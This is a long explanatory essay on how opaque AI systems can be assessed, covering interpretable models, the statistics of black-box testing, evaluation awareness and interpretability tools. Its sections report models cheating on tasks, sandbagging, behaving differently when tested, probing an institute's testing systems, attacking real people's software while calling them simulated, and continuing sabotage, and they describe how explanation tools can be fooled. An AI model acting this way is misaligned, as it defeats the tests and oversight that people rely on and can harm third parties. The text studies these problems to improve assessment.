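Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data, as she would with the people in a trial. They also think critics overestimate how much doctors normally explain. According to estimates they cite, as many as two in three patients have some symptom for which doctors give no biological cause, and about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone.

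Comparing patients this way is sensible, and developers make it possible when they publish who was in their data. It works for differences that somebody recorded, such as age and ethnicity. It would not have helped with the wolves, because nobody had listed snow as a characteristic of the photographs.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression,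 a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

Another method on the project produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that when the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have deprived asthmatics of the care that lowered their risk.

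The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the number attached to asthma and change it.

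An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the mistake. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a prediction that they would survive was usually correct. Someone who suspected the problem could have given a network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions. This requires no knowledge of the weights, but the tester would have had to think of asthma, pregnancy and every other factor that might distort the predictions. A randomised trial might also have exposed the error, through the deaths of asthmatics sent home because of the model's predictions.

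London instead concludes from the case that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing practice, and that the mistake was to use that prediction to decide who needed care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the model was right for "actuarial use", for example by a health insurer, but says that it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. As a remedy, London would make sure that the data suit the decision, while Caruana wants people to be able to read the model. The case supports Caruana's remedy, since the researchers seem to have noticed the mismatch only when they read the rule.

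### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

The researchers in the 1990s gave up accuracy in order to have a model they could read. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues no longer had to. They trained a new kind of model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on 4,352 others. The model adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

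Each f is a curve a doctor can view on a graph, and each g is a coloured map showing how two factors work together. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk, which the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patterns have a similar cause, and a doctor who agrees can delete or redraw those curves.

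Even this model was not fully explained. Its graph for age jumps at 67 and again at 86, and the researchers could only guess at reasons, such as retirement. A second model, which predicts whether patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, performed as well as the best opaque method. It has more than 4,000 terms, which nobody would read in full, so the researchers looked at the few that mattered most for particular patients.

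Rudin, who argued for a three-rule alternative to COMPAS, thinks that readable models can often match opaque ones on structured data such as medical records. Blackman and Veerapen object on mathematical grounds that developers limited to readable models choose from a smaller set, and the best model in a smaller set can equal the best in the full set but never beat it. That is true of the best possible models, but it doesn't show which model a developer will find with limited data and time. It also depends on what "best" measures, since the networks that scored best in the 1990s might have sent asthmatics home.

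The choice is starker for language, because nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Requiring readability there would in effect mean doing without large language models.

### The charge of lethal prejudice

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses diseases that a more accurate one would have found. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be lethal, because a correct diagnosis helps only if the doctor acts on it. They cite research showing that experts often reject a program's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake, especially if they find the program opaque.

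Suppose that doctors working alone find 80 of every 100 tumours. An opaque model finds 95, but doctors follow it only half the time. A readable model finds 90, and doctors follow it nine times in ten. If the doctors' choice to follow the model has nothing to do with how hard the case is, they find:

with the opaque model: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5 tumours

with the readable model: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 tumours

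The less accurate model does better, but the opaque model would do better if doctors followed it 70% of the time. Settling the dispute therefore requires measuring how doctors respond to these models. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that greater accuracy is not enough to justify opaque models, not that such models are unacceptable. London also wants trials that measure patients' health as well as accuracy, so the two sides would accept much the same evidence.

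The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough to justify a decision in everyday practice, and that the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it could improve care for future patients. On this view, a hospital could use an opaque model while researchers try to find out what it has detected.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that existing arguments do not make explainability necessary, but do count against black boxes that decide on their own. A doctor who treats the model as one source among several can still explain her decision and let the patient challenge it. This safeguard depends on the doctor noticing when the model is wrong, and Blackman and Veerapen cite a study in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. They use the study to argue that explanations may not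 help much, but it is also a reason to doubt that a human supervisor makes an opaque model safe.

### Judges, recruiters and doctors

The supervisor is also a kind of black box. A radiologist who spots a tumour cannot trace the brain activity that led her to it, and she may have thought of the reasons she gives afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are.

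There is some evidence for this double standard. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this happens because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

Holding AI to a higher standard of transparency isn't necessarily a mistake. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the argument against doing so into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and that, if so, nobody should ask for AI to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second. One reason to doubt it is that we may put up with opaque judges because nobody can redesign a judge's brain, while a developer can sometimes choose a different model. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022),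 in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

The reasons people give can also influence their later decisions, even when those reasons poorly describe what went on in the brain. A judge who says she gave a short sentence because the defendant was young is under some pressure to treat the next young defendant the same way. An explanation that a separate program produces for a neural network does not influence the network's later decisions in this way.

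Reasons also affect who is to blame. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that has passed its tests but recommends sending home a patient who needs a ventilator. If the doctor could see that the model's reasoning was faulty and followed the recommendation anyway, she shares the blame. If she couldn't see this, more of the blame falls on the people who built and tested the model.

The important difference for an assessor is that a test reveals more about a person than about a model. An exam for doctors covers a small part of what they will face, but examiners already know a lot about people. They can assume that a candidate who diagnoses pneumonia correctly also recognises a patient who has stopped breathing. They can't safely assume this of a neural network, which may score higher than any doctor and still make a mistake that no doctor would make.

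People can reasonably rely on things they cannot explain, as they do with drugs and doctors. A hospital could justify using a model nobody can explain to check retinal photographs if the model's weights stayed fixed, the hospital's patients and cameras resembled those in a trial, and the patients in that trial did better than they would have under ordinary care. The case for relying on a general-purpose model is much weaker, because it has no single use for a trial to test, and a good result on one task is limited evidence of how well it will do on another.

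## How much can testing show about a system nobody can read?

Heart patients die often enough that a trial of 10,000 can measure a drug's effect on deaths. But assessors of an AI system often worry about failures so rare that they hope to see none in testing. Suppose a developer asks a language model 10,000 medical questions and gets no dangerous answer. If several assumptions hold, statisticians can work out how much this result shows without knowing anything about the model's weights.

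### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model gives a dangerous answer to a question. It gives a safe answer with probability 1 − p, and n safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies:

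(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a model that gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests could still give them at a rate of 3 in 10,000. If people ask the model 100 million questions a day, that is 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

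| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

A computer can produce 300 million answers, but a doctor who spent a minute judging each one would need about 2,500 working years. Developers therefore use a second model as the grader, and its mistakes weaken the result. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

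### A third of a million years

Butler and Finelli described the problem before modern AI, in their classic 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered computers that control aircraft and reactors, where engineers may require a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure (the "rule of three"), or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 34 years.

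Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to repair each fault as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In one experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough for an aircraft, but the last fault would be so rare that testers would need more than 300,000 years to find it.

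The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions produce. Like the backup pumps, the versions may share a cause of failure. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, but two with a shared weakness might do so once in 10 million hours. A tester could run the second pair for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to accept a lower standard of reliability or to stop trying to prove reliability by experiment.

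Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 years to drive that far. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

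These calculations apply to all black-box testing, including tests of ordinary software, even when the code can be read. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

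An assessor may need only a modest claim about reliability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a neural network that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots are already looking for the signs themselves, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, and the limit for minor failures is 1 in 1,000 flight hours. About 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would meet that limit, which would take one machine four months.

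Pai explains that aviation guidelines do not use failure probabilities for ordinary software, but require more rigorous development when failures would be more dangerous. Khlaaf argued that these development requirements do not carry over to machine learning. The makers of a neural network therefore have to rely more on testing, so it matters more whether the rule of three applies.

It applies only if:

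- the test cases resemble real use;
- the trials are independent;
- the system stays the same;
- the system does not react to being tested.

### Failure rates depend on the users

Pai defines a model's probability of failure in a way that shows why the choice of test cases matters. For each possible input, write 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Multiply by how often that input occurs in use, then add up the results:

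P(failure) = Σ (1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × P(x occurs)

Suppose a model gives wrong doses for small children and is right about everything else. If 1 in 1,000 questions to a public chatbot concerns a small child's dose, the model fails on 0.1% of questions. In a children's hospital, where 1 question in 5 might concern a small child's dose, the same model would fail on 20%. The failure rate therefore depends on what users ask as well as on the model, and a change in the mix of questions (a distribution shift) can change it even if the weights stay the same. The argument also holds for the many language models that choose their words partly at random, except that each question then has a probability of failure instead of a fixed result.

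The formula also assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery and released the update anyway.

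Running ten times as many of the same tests would not have helped, because none of them counted flattery as a failure. OpenAI believes the update went wrong partly because it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. People often like flattery, so the trial that tested whether users liked the update was likely to miss a fault that their ratings had helped to create.

In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) say that a useful measure must be reliable, giving the same value each time it is applied to the same system, and valid, measuring what people want to know. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, are often more reliable than valid. A model may get almost the same score every time on a set of medical exam questions, but that score may not show how well it would advise patients, who can leave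 out important facts that an exam question would include. The score is also misleading if the questions and answers were in the model's training data.

A model may also get a high score by cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of hacking skill that its staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. If such an attempt succeeded unnoticed, the testers would record the task as solved and misjudge the model's hacking skill. OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders examine the validity of its own tests. Staff from the research group Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to the group's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026.

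### Twelve pictures of the same sign

The network in Pai's example gets twelve images of a sign as the aircraft approaches. Suppose it misses the sign in 1 image in 10. If the misses were independent, it would miss all twelve once in a trillion approaches. But the twelve images show the same sign in the same light. If 1 sign in 1,000 is too faded for the network to recognise, it will miss every image of that sign, and the pilots will get no warning on 1 approach in 1,000.

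Images of the same sign are not independent trials, so a tester who collected 12,000 images of 1,000 signs should count closer to 1,000 trials than 12,000. Tests of language models have the same problem when developers produce thousands of questions by changing the names and numbers in a few dozen templates. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it treats all versions of a template alike. If it does, 10,000 answers without a failure from 50 templates count as about 50 trials, and the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 6% instead of 0.03%.

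### When the system changes

Developers may replace a released model's weights every few months, and strictly, the count of trials without a failure then restarts at zero. A developer can argue that the old record is still evidence about the new version, but that argument is weaker than it would be for a carmaker that had changed a car's tyres, because the carmaker knows how tyres affect the car. OpenAI could not tell from the changed weights in April 2025 that its update would make the model flatter people.

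A developer can also change a product without changing the weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to new tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked misbehaviour by OpenAI's models in ChatGPT. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. The researchers warn that OpenAI altered ChatGPT's instructions during these periods, and people's questions change as well, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. An assessor relying on last month's rate would still have to find out what had changed since.

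### Behaving differently in a test

Some products behave differently when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads.

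Volkswagen's engineers wrote that deception, so investigators could look for the code and ask who had ordered it. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Investigators would then have no such code to find. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model that recognises a test could mislead the testers. It could perform below its ability on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or it could appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

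To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the ordinary tests as tests, along with 5.38% of the real conversations. They seem to have relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". If a model behaved well only when it thought it was being tested, it would look almost perfect in tests of this kind and misbehave in about 95% of real conversations.

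Some models can recognise a test when asked, and some also do so unprompted. In one group of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Newer models do this more often in some tests. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, UK AISI tested whether a version of the model behaved as Anthropic intended. The model raised the possibility that it was in such a test in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

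A model might also recognise a test and behave no differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, graders linked signs of test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know which way to correct the results.

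### Does it make models look safer?

Experiments on this have had mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did change the results, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false. A model might continue past a warning because it treats a test of caution as a test of persistence.

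Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in the same month, showed the opposite bias in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The task offered a tempting way to cheat, and Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice tested only a single task, did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the added line announced a test and also gave a strong hint about what it measured.

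A model's mistaken belief about a test can be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning describes the situation as unreal.

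More testing does not solve this problem. If the line about a benchmark appeared in every test of Fable 5.2 and never in use, a million tests would estimate the 7% very precisely but would not reveal the 34%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside testers therefore need access to a model's internals as well as its answers.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

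The rule of three counts every safe answer the same, even when the model was one unlucky word away from a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) takes into account how close the model came. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can often calculate how likely it was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it never gave it.

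Jones and colleagues look at the riskiest questions in a sample and at how the highest probability of a harmful answer rises as the sample grows. In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10¹² chance of producing the harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance, so the exponent has halved. They found that the exponent tends to shrink by a roughly constant factor each time the number of questions is multiplied by ten. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 30. A developer who had asked only 1,000 questions would almost certainly have seen no failure, but could still predict that failures would appear soon after release.

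Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against samples up to 1,000 times larger than the originals, for behaviour that included helping with dangerous chemistry. Counting failures alone cannot reach nearly that far. At that ratio, 10,000 test questions would support a forecast for 10 million, which is a tenth of a day's use for a chatbot that receives 100 million questions a day. Beyond the range anyone has checked, the forecast has the same weakness as Butler and Finelli's curve of repairs, because a trend that holds for fairly rare failures may not hold for much rarer ones. The forecast also assumes that future questions come from the same mix as the sample, which would no longer be true if a new group of users arrived or an attacker searched for the worst question.

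### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues made their tests more realistic by using real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed details that could identify the users, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The tests therefore covered the same mix of subjects as recent use, including subjects that no test designer would have thought of. The replayed conversations also gave few clues that they were tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

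The researchers used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after its release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the method was right in 12 of 13 cases, while the older tests were right in 7.

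The method was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test setup and the real product, and estimate that without them no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Assessors can't yet count on that accuracy, but few other tests produce a forecast that anyone could check.

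Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. For OpenAI's own coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate these systems' responses, using copies of the original files and records of earlier responses. A judging model that was shown a real run and an imitated one mistook the imitated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

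UK AISI also tries to make its tests resemble real work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. In other tests, UK AISI examined whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of bad behaviour. The rule of three also applies to the zero for Opus 4.7, so the strength of that result depends on the number of trials.

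Realistic tests also tend to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%, yet with 100 million conversations a day, the catastrophe would happen about ten times daily. They suggest choosing riskier conversations and correcting for this in the calculation, but that requires knowing which conversations are riskier. Old conversations are also a poor guide to a new model that can do things its predecessor could not, because users have not yet asked for those things.

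### What 270 million miles can establish

The remaining source of evidence is the product's record in use. Waymo's driverless cars have one of the largest records of any AI system that could physically hurt people. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in comparable driving.

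Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of this size. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had 180. A count of 180 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 (the square root of 180). The 95% range is therefore roughly 154 to 206, and the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. A fair comparison is harder to ensure than a large enough sample. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched its cars with people driving on similar streets, and on how many minor injuries human drivers never report.

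At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the record would be slightly too short to show that they are no more deadly than the average driver. Waymo also changed its software while it collected the miles, so the record covers a series of versions. A regulator can still reasonably give it weight, because each version did the same job and a sudden rise in crashes would have been visible.

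The neural networks in Waymo's cars are no easier to read than other large networks. Waymo can show so much about the cars' safety because they have one task, people usually notice an injury crash, and the cars can be compared with human drivers. Waymo also began in a few areas and then expanded, so it had evidence from easier conditions before its cars drove in harder ones.

Even this record does not cover every situation. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. An average over 270 million miles is little help in predicting how the cars will behave on closed freeways, because they had rarely encountered one.

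The developer of a chatbot can also release it to a few users first, and would collect a million conversations much faster than Waymo collected a million miles. But a patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may never find out that the advice was wrong, and the developer may never hear of it. A lack of complaints in a million conversations therefore doesn't show that the chatbot made no harmful mistakes.

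## Can tools that look inside a model supply the missing evidence?

If the chatbot's developer could see how it works out a dose, they wouldn't have to wait for patients to complain to discover errors. An engineer who finds two pumps in the same basement can immediately see a shared risk that thousands of tests might miss. Researchers have built several kinds of tool to get similar evidence about neural networks, and some developers already use them before releasing a model.

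Suppose one of these tools indicates that the chatbot takes the adult dose and scales it down by the child's weight. To rule out a fault, an assessor would need this explanation to be faithful, meaning that the model really calculates doses this way and doesn't just give answers that fit the description. The explanation would also have to be complete enough to exclude other influences on the dose, such as a brand name in the question, and hold for questions that nobody has examined. Revealing a fault is easier, because a faithful explanation of one wrong answer is enough.

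### A straight line through one prediction

Some popular tools explain a model's prediction without looking at its weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one called LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It makes many altered copies of one input, such as a photograph with different parts greyed out, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simpler model to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. This simpler model is usually a linear regression like the one for the mower's blade, and its coefficients serve as the explanation.

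The two-input neuron described earlier, which computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), is simple enough to check the method by hand. If the altered copies stay close to the original input, the fitted lines are:

near x₁ = 5, x₂ = 2: output = x₁ − x₂

near x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5: output = 0

near x₁ = 3, x₂ = 3: output ≈ 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + a small constant

The lines at (5, 2) and (1, 5) are exactly right near their own points, but each is wrong at the other point. The line at (3, 3) is wrong even near its own point, because a change in x₁ either changes the output by the same amount or doesn't change it at all, never by half as much.

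SHAP, another common tool, divides the output among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Starting from zero for both inputs, the calculation at (5, 2) is:

x₁ first: x₁ adds 5, then x₂ subtracts 2

x₂ first: x₂ adds 0, then x₁ adds 3

average: x₁ contributes 4 and x₂ contributes −1

LIME's linear approximation at the same point assigns 5 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. Both pairs add up to the true output of 3, and neither contains an arithmetic error, but they give an assessor two different answers about how much x₂ matters. He can resolve the disagreement for a single neuron by reading its formula, but he can't do that for a deep network.

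These tools can still expose faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the model in the wolves and snow example badly, then showed its predictions to 27 students who knew some machine learning. Ten of them trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did. The pneumonia researchers could have used such a tool to list suspicious factors to test, instead of having to think of asthma themselves.

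Rudin, who prefers models that people can read, argues that explanations of this kind can never be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%. Even if the two always agreed, they could still use different information. For example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might instead use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data.

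Saliency maps have a similar weakness. They colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, but may not show how the network uses those parts. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a husky, one explaining why it might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute.

A developer could also deceive these tools. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that classified real people by their race. It detected the artificial copies that the tools generate and classified those by an irrelevant factor, so the tools' explanations often pointed to that factor. Volkswagen used the same trick when it programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

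Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators gain little by requiring explanations after the fact and should focus on evidence such as clinical trials. That is reasonable if the explanation is meant to justify approval. It is less persuasive as advice to developers, who can use unreliable explanations to identify possible faults as long as they test each one.

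### Features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes by examining its neurons and the connections between them. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which has one of the largest teams in the field, describes its early successes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers studying image networks found neurons that responded to wheels, and a car detector that responded to wheels below the body of a car. In language models, though, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

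The reason is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them. Two neurons can hold three concepts as three directions on a plane, for example, and the concepts rarely get confused if they seldom occur together. To separate the patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on recordings of the first. If x is the list of neuron outputs at one moment, the autoencoder tries to rebuild it as a sum:

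x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. In a common version, training minimises:

(size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few patterns, called features, explain any one moment. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages in which it is most active, or have another AI model do so. Raising λ usually makes the features easier to name but the reconstruction less accurate, so the readable description leaves out part of what the network computes.

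According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for literal or figurative hesitation and one for music that expresses discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts, and an assessor who searched them for a dangerous concept and found nothing would have little evidence that the model lacked it.

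Researchers can change a feature inside a model and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Features therefore pass one test of faithfulness that LIME's coefficients do not have to pass.

Researchers also trace how features activate one another, in chains called circuits. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer and produced the same output. To check, Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

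There is good evidence that the explanation is faithful for this question, but it is far from complete. Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that their method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple questions, and that a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result. The model may also use a different circuit for a city less famous than Dallas. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which people had traced a small number by hand.

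Newer tools replace some of this labour with descriptions in ordinary language. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its internal numbers into readable text, and its *Alignment Science Blog* lists a method from April 2026 that trains a model to report behaviour it learned in later training. An assessor can read a sentence much faster than a circuit. But a fluent description can be wrong, so researchers still need to change the model's internal state and check that its behaviour changes as expected from the description.

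### A hidden aim and four teams

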